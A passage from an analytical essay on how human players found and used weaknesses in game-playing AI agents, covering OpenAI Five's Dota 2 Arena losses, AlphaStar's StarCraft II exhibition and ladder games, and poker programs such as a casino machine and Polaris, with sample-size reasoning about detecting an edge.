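Tencent's agent lost about four times as often, but its opponents were much stronger on average and had something to win. The two agents also play different games and can't play each other, so their loss rates don't show which is stronger.

Prizes alone do not guarantee that people will find an exploit. At a games fair in China in August 2019, Tencent offered a $600 phone to anyone who could beat its one-on-one agent. The agent lost only 4 of 2,100 matches, according to *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI's one-on-one agent did far worse with a similar crowd in 2017.

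The five-player test was large enough to estimate the agent's win rate to within 0.04 percentage points, but that rate is again an average over everyone who played. The agent would still have won 97.7% of its games if 100 teams had each learned a reliable exploit and won 100 games with it, accounting for 10,000 of the 14,767 losses. The losses could equally have come from thousands of teams that each won only once. Distinguishing between these cases would require results for each team, like those that revealed the ten wins in the Arena.

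## How teams beat OpenAI Five repeatedly

The team that won ten games in the Arena avoided fighting OpenAI Five and attacked its buildings instead. ONE Esports briefly described the strategy after the event without naming the team. Statements by OpenAI's developers are consistent with several parts of the account.

### The strategy step by step

A five-on-five game of Dota 2 ends when one team destroys the other's Ancient, the main building in its base. Nobody can damage the Ancient until the last towers in front of it have fallen. OpenAI Five usually got that far by winning fights. The statistics site Dotabuff analysed the two games against OG and observed that the agent kept moving heroes between lanes so that three of them could attack two opponents, an ambush players call a gank. Dotabuff credited most of the agent's success to its excellent split-second decisions in fights.

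The team with ten wins spread out over the three lanes instead, a strategy called split pushing. Harsono explains in *Dota 2 Split Pushing Guide* that pressure on towers in several lanes forces the opponents to move around the map. OpenAI Five did best when its heroes were grouped, but if all five chased one player, the others could damage buildings elsewhere, and separating meant giving up its main advantage. One of OG's players had also thought of split pushing.

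The players also killed the agent's creeps before they could get near the human base, a tactic called creep cutting. Most buildings in Dota 2 have backdoor protection, which makes them much harder to destroy unless the attackers' creeps are nearby. Without creeps, even five heroes destroy them slowly. Creep cutting also clears the way for the human team's own creeps. The creep-pulling trick of 2017 had a similar effect.

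A player who cuts creeps far from any teammate is easy to ambush. The team used invisibility, which some heroes and items provide, to avoid this. An invisible hero can escape, or walk up to a building, damage it and leave. Human teams facing invisible heroes buy items that reveal them, but the agent had not yet learned to cope with invisible heroes.

Finally, the players bought items that help heroes damage buildings. According to ONE Esports, the agent did not react enough to threats against its Ancient. Once the last towers had fallen, the players could destroy the Ancient quickly without winning a fight first.

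Split pushing also works against people, so on its own it would count as ordinary good play. Using invisibility and rushing the Ancient look more like exploits, because a good human team would buy items to reveal the invisible heroes and hurry back to defend its Ancient. The ten wins probably came from a mixture of good play and exploits.

The team managed this even though the heroes best suited to split pushing were not among the 17. Their absence probably helped the agent.

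### Who won and how much skill it took

Alpha Red, the Thai professionals who won first, seem to have played differently. ONE Esports gives the kill score of their 45-minute game as 34–24, so the two teams must have fought a lot. Alpha Red may have outplayed the agent or had some luck, and nothing in the score points to an exploit.

The winners' MMR averaged 6,500, and GamesBeat reported that 63% of them held Immortal, the game's highest rank. They were very good players, but most were probably weaker than the professionals the agent had been beating since October 2018. Their wins are easier to explain if they had found a specific weakness, though they also had more attempts.

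Players could easily find information about the agent's weaknesses on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service. In nadipity's Reddit thread, one participant said the agent was weak against split pushing and Shrapnel, a spell that damages heroes within an area. Another explained that the agent couldn't see where Shrapnel landed, so its heroes walked into it and left only after they took damage. The developer suchenzang agreed that the agent did not receive all the information available in the game.

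Still, only 29 teams won any games, so knowing about split pushing clearly wasn't enough. Five players had to act separately for a whole game, which typically lasts about 45 minutes. Each had to judge how far to advance and when to run, against an opponent that punished mistakes quickly. Creep pulling in 2017 required much less skill and no teammates. Irpan had expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, but split pushing was much harder to copy than most strategies of that kind.

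ONE Esports also mentions "allegations of cheating from the human players' side". The article gives no details, so this could mean that people accused the winners or that human players accused OpenAI. During the Arena, suchenzang wrote that the developers would watch the games people won and look for anything unusual. In their paper, Berner and colleagues later counted all 42 losses, so the developers probably found no good reason to exclude any.

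### Earlier losses in long games

Earlier versions of the agent had already struggled when opponents survived its first attacks. According to Berner and colleagues, the agent initially preferred large group fights to collecting resources for later. It won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if its opponents avoided early fights, it fell too far behind to recover and lost, often after more than 45 minutes.

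On 5 August 2018 OpenAI Five played three games against a team of former professionals and commentators. OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent won the first two in 22 and 25 minutes. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose the agent's heroes, and they deliberately chose a bad combination. Before the game started, the agent's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9%. The estimate rose to 17% at one point, but the agent lost after almost 36 minutes.

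This loss shows how much the agent depended on suitable heroes. It is weak evidence of an exploit, because strong human players might have lost with the same heroes, and opponents normally can't choose the agent's heroes. In the Arena, OpenAI's program picked them, so players had to put the agent in a bad position some other way. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* quoted a suggestion from the 2018 event that, since nobody could beat the agent mechanically, people would have to use items, skills and the hidden parts of the map in unexpected ways. The team with ten wins did much of this eight months later.

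Professional teams beat OpenAI Five soon after the August event. Team Secret lost its first private game in 17 minutes but won the next two, which lasted 49 and 39 minutes. At The International later that month, the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each of its two games but lost both. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the first loss to "high-level strategic pushes" by the human team, paiN Gaming.

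Berner and colleagues list 24 games against human teams from June 2018 to April 2019, with the length of each. Sorting them by length gives a striking result:

| Period | Games of up to 35 minutes | Longer games |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2018 | 7 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 5 lost |
| October 2018 to April 2019 | 9 won, 0 lost | 3 won, 0 lost |

How games end partly explains the pattern in the first period. An agent that is far ahead wins quickly, and human teams surrendered nine of the 24 games, while the agent never did. The 35-minute limit was also chosen after the results were known, but the agent still lost every long game it played that summer.

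By April 2019, OpenAI Five seemed to no longer fall apart when it was behind, but the evidence was only three long games, two of them against the same team. Berner and colleagues write that later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind. After the OG match, gwern asked whether the agent still had the problem, since OG had never put it behind. Teams in the Arena had enough attempts to do so.

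### Fixed rules that training could not change

Brockman tweeted that the agent's scripted parts were "just a handicap" and that the agent could still learn many other aspects of the game, such as invisibility.

The most important scripts controlled purchases. Each hero bought its main items in a fixed order, whatever the opponents did. A separate rule restocked the hero's consumables, which are items it uses up, until a certain time. Nadipity confirmed that the agent did not choose when to buy wards, which players place on the map to see enemies.

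These scripts probably made invisibility more effective, though OpenAI's developers did not make this connection. Players usually reveal invisible heroes with items such as special wards and consumable dust. An agent that can't decide to buy these items can't respond properly when an opponent starts relying on invisibility. If the rule for consumables also covered these items, the agent would have stopped buying them in long games, when the team with ten wins needed to stay hidden.

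OpenAI had also scripted the courier, but that script probably mattered less, since ONE Esports does not mention it when describing the strategy.

More training would not have changed the scripts, but the developers could have replaced them. In August 2018, after its losses, OpenAI said that it needed to remove the last scripts, among other things. The developer FakePsyho wrote in the Reddit thread that experiments with letting the agent choose its own items were promising, but the team ran out of time. The agent had also learned to swap items between its active slots and its backpack about as well as the script did. The developers removed this ability before the OG match because they suspected recent additions were making training unstable.

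Berner and colleagues later explained that they saw no reason to remove the remaining scripts because the agent was already superhuman. That reasoning makes sense for beating champions in a short match, but not for making the agent hard to exploit, because an attacker needs only one weakness and the scripts behaved the same way in every game.

### Why the agent handled invisibility badly

The agent's trouble with invisibility did not come from a lack of invisible opponents. The hero Riki can stay invisible for long periods, and OpenAI had included him in the pool since 2018. If each training game used ten different heroes drawn at random from the final pool of 17, Riki appeared in

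10/17 ≈ 59%

of them. The agent must have met him in an enormous number of games.

In training, OpenAI Five faced Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, only as its own copies played him. Berner and colleagues note that humans play him very differently. OpenAI Five plausibly learned to handle a Riki who didn't use invisibility to sneak up on buildings, and so was unprepared for human players who did.

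Invisibility alone was not enough to beat the agent. OG picked Riki, an invisible hero, in its first game and lost. A Dotabuff reader remarked that Riki caused some problems early on but rarely found a target, because the agent's heroes were almost never alone. Split pushing may have solved this problem by giving an invisible hero buildings to attack and the agent a reason to separate its heroes.

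Brockman was probably right that the agent could have learned to deal with invisibility. When a participant in the Reddit thread suggested training it in special practice situations, suchenzang replied that the developers had tried several versions of this idea. One had worked for Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. Early in training the agent always lost to Roshan and learned to stay away, so the developers randomized his health in each game. Sometimes he was weak enough to kill, and the agent could discover that killing him was worthwhile. Invisibility is harder to teach this way while a script decides whether the agent owns the items it needs.

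### Opponents that liked to fight

OpenAI Five trained against current and older versions of itself, which also tended to fight in groups, the older ones even more so. It therefore probably rarely or never faced a team that avoided fights for a whole game, cut creeps and attacked buildings while invisible. This is an inference, but it fits what the developers said. Suchenzang wrote that the agent had learned to counter the strategies it developed during training, which gives no reason to expect it to counter others well.

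FakePsyho described a related mistake. The agent coordinated so well that its attacks with all five heroes were much more dangerous than those of human teams. But it had trained through self-play, against opponents that could defend as well as it could attack, so it greatly underestimated how effective these attacks would be against people and was too cautious about using them.

OpenAI had tried to make training more varied. At one stage the agent's heroes all gathered in a single lane and fought anyone who came, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning each hero to random lanes and penalising it for leaving them, though a later small-scale test suggested that this made little difference. The random assignments must have spread some training opponents across the map, so the first step of the winning strategy was not completely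 new to the agent, although its combination with the other steps probably was.

The purchases may also have been unfamiliar to OpenAI Five. During training, OpenAI randomly changed the heroes' item lists, adding items that people usually bought for each hero, so a hero would rarely have carried an unusual item for destroying buildings. The early magic wand purchase used to beat the one-on-one agent in 2017 had been missing from training for a similar reason.

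The agent's failure to defend its Ancient is harder to explain. Its training gave it a strong incentive to do so. Winning was worth 5 points of reward and losing cost 5, however long the game lasted. OpenAI multiplied all other rewards by a factor that shrank over time:

0.6^(T / 10 minutes),

where T is the time since the start. After 45 minutes the factor was about 0.1, so gold, kills and towers counted for only a tenth of their original value, while the result still counted in full. The agent also had the necessary information, because it received the health of its buildings at every step. The most likely explanation is that its heroes were too far away when the attack began. Against copies of itself, an attack on the Ancient usually followed a lost fight, and the agent may never have learned to expect one without that warning.

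### The retrained version nobody attacked

OpenAI changed the agent more than twenty times during its ten months of training, as it added features and Dota 2 received updates. Each time, the developers carried over what the network had learned. To check how well this had worked, they trained a new agent called Rerun from scratch, using only the final version of the game and the final network design. Rerun's training began on 18 May 2019, took about two months and used roughly a fifth of the computing power needed for OpenAI Five.

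Berner and colleagues believe that Rerun would have kept improving with more training. But its win rate of over 98% against the final OpenAI Five is weak evidence of how well it could handle split pushing, because OpenAI Five did not play like the team with ten wins. An agent can beat OpenAI Five almost every time by getting much better at group fights, without learning to defend against people who avoid those fights.

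The strategy might have worked against Rerun too. Rerun also learned by playing against itself, and OpenAI trained it in the same final environment, which presumably included the scripts. It also learned with a shorter time horizon, a setting that determines how far into the future rewards count. OpenAI had raised this from one minute to 14 minutes during OpenAI Five's training, but Rerun only got to six minutes before it reached OpenAI Five's level. Slow strategies that pay off late in the game may therefore have been at least as hard for Rerun to anticipate as for OpenAI Five.

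However, Rerun may have been strong enough to win before a split push had time to work. Ten games against the team that had won ten in the Arena would have been a good test, but OpenAI never opened Rerun to the public. Berner and colleagues list no matches against human teams after the one with OG, so nobody knows whether the strategy would have worked against Rerun.

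## AlphaStar in exhibition matches and on the public StarCraft II ladder

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, won all ten games against two professionals in December 2018. A month later, one of them beat it with a trick that sent its army back and forth across the map. DeepMind then trained a new version, which reached the top league on the public ladder in 2019. It played anonymously against players who had opted in, so they had very little chance to look for exploits.

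### Workers, armies and scouting

In StarCraft II, two players build bases in different parts of a map and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have almost completely different units. Workers gather resources, which players use to make more workers, buildings and soldiers. Players can see only the areas near their own units and buildings, so they have to send units out to scout.

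Much of the strategy is deciding how long to delay building an army. According to The Escapist, a worker costs 50 units of money and brings in about 40 a minute, so it pays for itself in 75 seconds. A player who builds only workers soon has a strong economy but will lose to a rush, an attack in the first few minutes. Rushing means giving up income, and the player gets nothing in return if the attack fails. Harassment is a cheaper kind of attack, in which a few units raid the opponent's base to kill workers and distract the army.

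### Ten games against ten agents

The first version of AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, and DeepMind trained it on a single map. On 12 December 2018, it beat TLO, a professional who normally plays Zerg, 5–0. A week later it beat MaNa, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, by the same score. DeepMind kept both results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019.

Each of the ten games was against a different agent. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that many agents had trained against each other in what the company called a league. The developers then calculated which mixture of these agents was hardest to exploit and drew the ten opponents from it. David Silver, who co-led the project, described the chosen agents as "the least exploitable set of five agents", according to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike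 Back* (2019).

A mixture of agents can be hard to exploit even if each agent in it is easy to exploit. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors agent always throws rock, another always throws paper and a third always throws scissors. Each loses every round to an opponent who throws the move that beats it, but an opponent who faces one of the three at random, without knowing which, can only break even on average. This protection disappears if the opponent plays the same agent twice. DeepMind's method was sensible for winning a short match, but it makes the ten wins weak evidence about any single agent's worst-case strength. The developers had also measured exploitability only against other agents in the league, and people might play differently.

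The Escapist's *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II* says that the players often spotted a weakness during a game they went on to lose, and felt they could have used it in a rematch with the same agent, which they never got. The agents also had different styles, so a plan that would have beaten one might have failed against the next. One built large numbers of Disruptors, which fire explosive shots, while others relied on Stalkers, walking gunners that can learn to teleport short distances.

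AlphaStar was especially hard to beat in a direct fight. In one game, it controlled Stalkers on three fronts at once and destroyed MaNa's army of about eight Immortals, heavy walkers that normally destroy Stalkers. "That's not human," said a commentator quoted in Vice's *DeepMind’s StarCraft victory was as worrying as it was impressive*.

DeepMind had limited the agents' speed and concluded that they won through better decisions. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the fights and thought that speed was probably the main reason. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, it had at least one five-second burst of fighting at nearly 500 precise actions a minute or more. Korzekwa found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. MaNa therefore had a good reason to look for a way to win that did not require matching AlphaStar's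 speed in combat.

### How MaNa won the live game

The broadcast ended with a live game between MaNa and an eleventh agent. The earlier agents could see everything visible to their units, anywhere on the map. This one had to move a camera, as people do, and could act only within the camera's view. DeepMind had trained it for only seven days, but its league rating was almost as high as that of a similar agent without the camera.

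AlphaStar started well, damaging MaNa's economy by harassing his workers. It then built an army mostly of Stalkers and sent it towards his base. MaNa loaded two Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them in AlphaStar's base. The Immortals could do some damage but weren't a serious threat. According to The Escapist, AlphaStar marched its entire army home. When the army arrived, MaNa picked up his units and flew away. When the army set out again, MaNa returned, and the army turned back again.

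MaNa also had an Observer, an invisible flying scout, watching AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar never reacted to it. While the Stalkers walked back and forth, MaNa had time to build a large army of Immortals, and he then attacked and won.

AlphaStar could have left a few Stalkers at home, built some defences, or ignored the two Immortals and continued its attack. One or two flying fighters could have dealt with the Warp Prism. Instead, AlphaStar ordered another Oracle, a flying raider that can't shoot at air units, as viewers noticed in the discussion under *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site TeamLiquid. AlphaStar also failed to split up its Stalkers when it had the Warp Prism cornered.

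Another commenter in the same thread argued that the problem was that AlphaStar had responded to the Warp Prism "perfectly consistently". Even a frozen agent can keep track of earlier events in the same game, so AlphaStar could in principle have reacted differently to the fifth drop than to the first. But it would have had to learn in training that repeated drops require a different response, and its opponents in the league had probably never attacked this way. Each drop put AlphaStar in much the same situation as the last, so it responded the same way.

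MaNa's plan counts as an exploit because it depended on this specific weakness. Dropping a few units in an opponent's base is ordinary harassment. It might pull a human's army home once or twice, but a professional would then leave some defenders behind. MaNa won only one game this way, so the result doesn't show how often he could have repeated it.

It is also unclear how many of the agents had the same weakness. Korzekwa suspected that the camera and the short training were the main causes. The live agent had trained for about as long as those that beat TLO, and in the league those agents lost 94% of their games to the ones that beat MaNa. The live agent also seemed less willing to split its army than the earlier agents, which would make sense if it had trouble keeping track of things off screen. The other possibility is that all the agents had the flaw and MaNa needed several games to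 find it. He had already lost five games to AlphaStar and had five weeks to think about them. Later games on the public ladder somewhat supported this second explanation.

### The ladder trial

For the ladder, DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three races, and these networks played the full game on the same maps as everyone else. DeepMind also worked out new limits with TLO. According to its October report, *AlphaStar* (2019), the agents had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute.

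The limits brought AlphaStar closer to human conditions but did not remove its advantages. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, found that the Protoss agent averaged 200 actions a minute and its opponents 247. But people repeat many clicks that have no effect, and when only useful actions are counted, AlphaStar averaged 182 a minute and its opponents 154. AlphaStar could also see and select its own units outside the camera's view, which a human can do only in a limited way with shortcut keys.

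DeepMind tested the agents at three stages of training:

| Version | Training | Result | Replays released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation of human games | Better than 84% of active players | 90 |
| Mid | 27 days | Top 0.5% | 180 |
| Final | 44 days | Better than 99.8% of active players | 90 |

The final version won 61 of its 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Liu's list of those games gives each opponent's league. Grandmaster, the top league, is for the best 200 players in a region, and Master is the league below it. The table shows wins first and losses second:

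| AlphaStar's race | Against Grandmasters | Against Masters | Against unranked players | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 11–3 | 14–1 | 0–1 | 25–5 |
| Terran | 5–10 | 13–1 | 0–1 | 18–12 |
| Zerg | 7–6 | 11–5 | 0–1 | 18–12 |
| All | 23–19 | 38–7 | 0–3 | 61–29 |

AlphaStar won 84% of its games against Masters but only 55% against Grandmasters, and the Terran agent lost two thirds of its games against Grandmasters. These are small samples, and one of the Protoss wins came when the opponent quit after a second.

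AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of players, but with about 90,000 players on the European ladder, up to 180 people could still have been ahead of it. Scientific American reported that AlphaStar, unlike programs for chess and Go, could not beat the world's best player. It was therefore not superhuman in the sense of beating the best humans, although one AI researcher quoted in the article called it "essentially superhuman". So when a Grandmaster beat AlphaStar, the simplest explanation is often that the Grandmaster played better.

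### Why players could not hunt for exploits

Silver said DeepMind wanted the trial to be "like a blind experiment", but it did not disguise AlphaStar perfectly. After AlphaStar had played 50 games, some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. They saw actions in the replays that would be extremely difficult for a person. DeepMind responded by regularly switching accounts and using other tricks.

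People could also recognise AlphaStar by its habits. Korzekwa describes how Lowko, a Dutch streamer, noticed his opponent behaving strangely near the end of a game that Lowko won. In the replay, he saw that the opponent had never used control groups, the shortcut keys strong players use to select their units. But recognising AlphaStar after a game was little help to a player who wanted to repeat a trick, because the next opponent would probably be someone else.

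Even if AlphaStar had not played anonymously, players would have had few chances to try a strategy against it again, because the final agents played only 30 games per race. A player who found a strategy as good as the one used by the team with ten wins in the OpenAI Five Arena would probably have beaten AlphaStar once without realizing it, then moved on.

### What the replays revealed

Dave Churchill, who organises an annual competition for StarCraft software, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program yet but remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. Readers can check this against the replays if they track which version of AlphaStar was playing.

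In one replay, a Terran agent built factories around its own new units so that they couldn't get out. Terran players can lift factories off the ground and move them, but AlphaStar destroyed one and started rebuilding it before the units had left. The replay's file name, AlphaStarMid_042_TvT, shows that this was the version from the middle of training, so the final agent may have learned to avoid the mistake. Korzekwa reported similar problems in September 2019, including buildings that blocked AlphaStar into its own base and a failure to change tactics that weren't working. It is unclear which versions of AlphaStar played those games.

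Liu studied the 90 replays of the final agents and found that the agents were predictable. In 28 of 30 games, the Zerg agent opened with a second base followed by Ravagers, a unit with a long-range attack. In 27 of 30, the Protoss agent used Adepts, light soldiers that kill workers quickly, followed by Oracles. An opponent who knew about these openings could have prepared for them.

The agents also scouted little. The Zerg agent never sent a worker to scout and relied on slower flying units. The Terran agent scouted only in some games against other Terrans, and then only near its own base. The Protoss agent scouted in half of its games but didn't always respond to what it found. In one game, it saw that its Zerg opponent had not built a second base, and then saw three workers leaving the first base. Both are signs of a rush, but the agent didn't prepare for one, and it lost.

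Rushes seem to have worked unusually well against the final agents. In 18 of Liu's one- or two-line game descriptions, the opponent put up buildings near one of AlphaStar's bases early on, to attack or to block expansion. AlphaStar lost 14 of those games (78%), compared with 15 of the other 72 (21%). The real gap was probably smaller, since such short descriptions are more likely to mention a rush that worked than one that failed.

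Several of these losses were to cannon rushes, in which a Protoss player secretly builds gun towers near the opponent's base. According to Liu, AlphaStar had learned to defend against the usual version. One player placed two other buildings in a narrow space and put a tower between them. AlphaStar's workers divided their attack among the buildings and failed to destroy the tower before it was finished. This is good evidence for Churchill's criticism, because a small change to the rush defeated a defence AlphaStar had already learned.

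Cannon rushes also work against humans, so the players were probably using openings they liked. They didn't need to know about AlphaStar's weakness to benefit from it. But a player who always builds a second base without scouting is an easy target for a rush. If AlphaStar had played unlimited games on a public account, people would probably have noticed this quickly and rushed it every time.

Liu interprets some other mistakes as a lack of reasoning. In one game, a Zerg opponent defended with Lurkers, which are invisible when they attack. AlphaStar's army advanced and retreated for minutes without AlphaStar building a detector to reveal them. Liu asks whether the agent had learned that invisible units call for a detector. But according to Liu's own summary of the game, AlphaStar had an Observer, which can detect invisible units, and did not replace it after the opponent killed it. The agent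 may well have learned to build Observers without learning when it needed another one.

Another opponent covered the site of the Terran agent's second base with creep, a Zerg ground cover on which Terrans can't build. AlphaStar kept trying to build there for about five minutes. As with the march back and forth in MaNa's game, the agent repeated a failing action instead of trying something else.

Two of the Zerg agent's losses resemble MaNa's win even more closely. One opponent used a Warp Prism and two Archons, powerful Protoss fighters, to keep drawing AlphaStar's army away. The other used a Warp Prism and two Immortals to do the same. These agents had trained for 44 days, so too little training probably doesn't fully explain the January loss. Both versions had a camera, which may still have contributed. Two games are not much evidence, but they suggest that the weakness wasn't unique to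 the agent MaNa faced. In October 2019 MaNa said that he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

### League training and its exploiters

DeepMind had tried to find such weaknesses before people did. It first trained the agents to imitate human games. *Autonomous maneuver decision-making method based on reinforcement learning*, a paper on air combat that summarises AlphaStar's method, reports that this training used 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. The agents then improved by playing each other. In ordinary self-play, an agent can cycle through strategies, forgetting how to beat its earlier versions. DeepMind found that training against a mixture of all past strategies was not enough to produce strong agents.

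The company's solution was to include opponents that were not trying to become good players in general. DeepMind compares them to a friend who practises one particular strategy to expose the flaws in your game. The league for the ladder agents had three groups:

| Group | Trains to beat | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | Everyone in the league, including old versions | To become the agents that play people |
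| Main exploiters | The main agents | To find flaws in the main agents |
| League exploiters | The league as a whole | To find strategies that the whole league handles badly |

Suppose a main exploiter finds a rush that beats the current Protoss agent. The Protoss agent then faces this rush in training and keeps losing until it learns a defence, after which the exploiter has to find something else. Frozen copies of earlier agents stay in the league, so the main agent also has to retain its old defences. OpenAI had done something similar by hand with the early magic wand in 2017, but the league does not need a human to find the problem.

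A main exploiter is much like an adversarial policy, except that its target keeps learning. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* analysed the results of 888 agents from the final league and found that specialised exploiters formed a separate group. The main agents were generally stronger than the league exploiters. This fits their intended roles, but it doesn't show how well the main agents could resist human players.

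The exploiters could search for weaknesses on a scale no group of human testers could match. In the January league, a single agent gained up to 200 years of playing experience in two weeks. During training, exploiters were therefore likely to find weaknesses they could reach through small improvements to their play, and the main agents could learn to fix them.

But exploiters search differently from people. An agent improves mainly by trying slightly different actions and repeating those that lead to wins. To discover MaNa's plan, it would have to drop units, withdraw them before they died, wait for the opposing army to leave, return, and win often enough for training to reinforce the whole sequence. MaNa only had to see the army turn around once to guess that it might do so again.

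Training on human games partly addressed this problem by giving AlphaStar opponents that played somewhat like people, which OpenAI Five never had. Liu points out that DeepMind also rewarded agents for following human build orders and penalised them for moving too far from the policy they had learned by imitation. This kept common human strategies in the league but probably made the exploiters less likely to find unusual ones.

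League training can also leave out variations on a strategy it includes. In the January league, agents often used cannon rushes early in training but later dropped them. An agent can learn to stop the cannon rushes it meets in training and still lose to one with the buildings placed differently, as happened on the ladder.

Exploiters are therefore a good way to remove many weaknesses before release, but they don't replace testing by people who try to beat the finished agent, because people can keep learning about a frozen agent for as long as they have access to it, long after the exploiters stop searching at the end of training.

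## Poker programs that people attacked, and one with a proven limit

MaNa could see that his trick against AlphaStar was working because its army turned around every time. Poker players rarely get such clear feedback. Luck decides so many hands that even days of wins or losses can fail to show whether a plan is good. Professionals have attacked several poker programs at length, often convinced that they had found a weakness, but the results seldom proved them right or wrong. For one version of the game, though, researchers have calculated that even a perfect opponent could win almost nothing from a program called Cepheus.

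### Limit and no-limit hold'em

Texas hold'em is the most popular form of poker, and a heads-up game has two players. Before each hand, one player puts a fixed bet, the big blind, into the pot, and the other puts in half as much, the small blind. Each player gets two private cards. A player can then fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. The dealer turns three shared cards face up, and the players bet again. They also bet after a fourth shared card and after a fifth. If neither player folds, the one who can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared cards wins the pot. The players swap blinds after every hand.

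In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three choices. In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any number of chips, up to everything they have, which makes the game far larger. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) counts about 3 × 10^14 situations in which a player of the limit game has to make a decision. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm) gives a figure of 10^161 for the no-limit game.

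Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/g (the g stands for game, meaning one hand). Someone who folds every hand loses a big blind half the time and half a big blind the rest, an average of 750 mbb/g. A professional typically hopes to win at least 50 mbb/g from a weaker player, which is 50 cents a hand with a $10 big blind.

### A casino machine with a fixed strategy

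UPI (2011) reported in November that the slot machine manufacturer International Game Technology was about to introduce a machine called Texas Hold'em Heads Up Poker at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. The machine played limit hold'em for money, using neural networks that Fredrik Dahl had developed.

According to *The Brain*, an anonymous blog post about the machine, Dahl originally designed it to adjust to its opponents. It played aggressively against people who folded a lot and set traps for people who bet a lot. But casino regulators do not let gaming machines adapt to individual customers, so the commercial version had to play a champion the same way as a beginner. This meant anyone could study its fixed strategy for as long as they had money to play.

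The blogger thought the ban on adapting had helped the machine, because a program that changes its play to take advantage of one opponent gives that opponent something to take advantage of in return. David Sklansky, a well-known poker author, made the same point after playing it for a few minutes. A fixed strategy can be unbeatable, but only if it is very close to perfect play. Any hole in it stays open, because the program isn't allowed to adapt. Sklansky expected very good players to beat the machine by a small margin, with a strategy somewhat different from the one they would use against people.

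Many professionals tried to beat the machine. Anthony Rivera, a high-stakes limit hold'em player, had watched about ten heads-up specialists play it. Each had a special strategy and was convinced it was the one that worked, but Rivera thought they had all got at least one assumption wrong. Rivera expected to be able to break even after 100 hours of practice, but would rather play craps.

The people selling the machine did not agree on how good it was either. According to the blogger, the manufacturer estimated that about 100 people in the world could beat it regularly. Gregg Giuffria, whose company had developed it, told Pempus in *Technology Exists For Unstoppable Heads-Up No-Limit Hold'em Machine, Says Vegas Gamesmaker* that nobody could beat it over time, although customers could have winning sessions. He also said that the company had spent three years making the machine weaker, since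 nobody would pay to play a game they could not win. That makes a real weakness more likely. Nobody seems to have published the machine's exploitability (how much a perfect opponent would gain against it), so one or two of the ten professionals may have been right, but they had no good way to find out.

### How many hands it takes to confirm an edge

In heads-up limit hold'em, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. The standard deviation of a player's average result shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. A player who only breaks even in the long run will finish more than 1.64 standard deviations ahead 5% of the time, so a result has to be at least that good to count as evidence of an edge at 95% confidence. The number of hands needed is therefore

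hands = (1.64 × 5 / edge)²,

with the edge in big blinds per hand. For an edge of 50 mbb/g, or 0.05 big blinds, this gives (164)² ≈ 27,000 hands. The table assumes 200 hands an hour:

| Edge (mbb/g) | Hands needed | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,700 | 34 hours |
| 50 | 27,000 | 134 hours |
| 10 | 670,000 | 3,400 hours |
| 1 | 67 million | 77 years at 12 hours a day |

Even these numbers are too low to detect an edge reliably. A player whose true edge is exactly 50 mbb/g has only a 50% chance of passing the test after 27,000 hands, because bad luck is as common as good luck. To pass it 95% of the time, the player would need about 108,000 hands.

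Suppose that ten professionals each play 1,000 hands, or about five hours, against the casino machine, and that each would lose 50 mbb/g in the long run. The standard deviation of each player's average is then about 158 mbb/g, three times the size of the disadvantage. Each player has a 38% chance of finishing ahead, so on average about four of the ten would make a profit and could wrongly credit it to their strategy. The chance that all ten would lose is less than 1%. Rivera's 100 hours would be a much better test, but after 20,000 hands the average would still be uncertain by about 70 mbb/g in either direction.

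Players also choose when to stop. Bowling and colleagues mention that people may keep playing while they are ahead and quit when they are losing, which would make a collection of personal records look better than it should. If many people try many methods, the method with the highest score is more likely to be the luckiest than the best.

### Polaris and Claudico

Organised matches are better recorded, but they can be too short to separate skill from luck. In 2007 two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, played Polaris, a limit program from the University of Alberta. According to a report in the university's *The First Man-Machine*, Eslami felt by the final session that he could see the weakness in its play, and he turned a $600 deficit into a $460 profit. The two players finished $395 ahead after 4,000 hands, or about 10 mbb/g with a big blind of $10. Luck would normally move the result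 of 4,000 hands by around $3,200 either way, so the match was in effect a draw, as Eslami admitted.

Eslami was right that Polaris had a weakness. Bowling and colleagues later calculated that a perfect opponent would have won 276 mbb/g from the 2007 version, or about $11,000 over the match, so the professionals fell far short of fully exploiting the weakness.

For the 2008 rematch, the developers had Polaris switch strategies when its opponents did, according to the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine*. This makes it harder for players to share what they learn, since they may have faced different strategies. Polaris narrowly won, but its exploitability had dropped only to 235 mbb/g, so the win is little evidence of whether the old weaknesses were gone.

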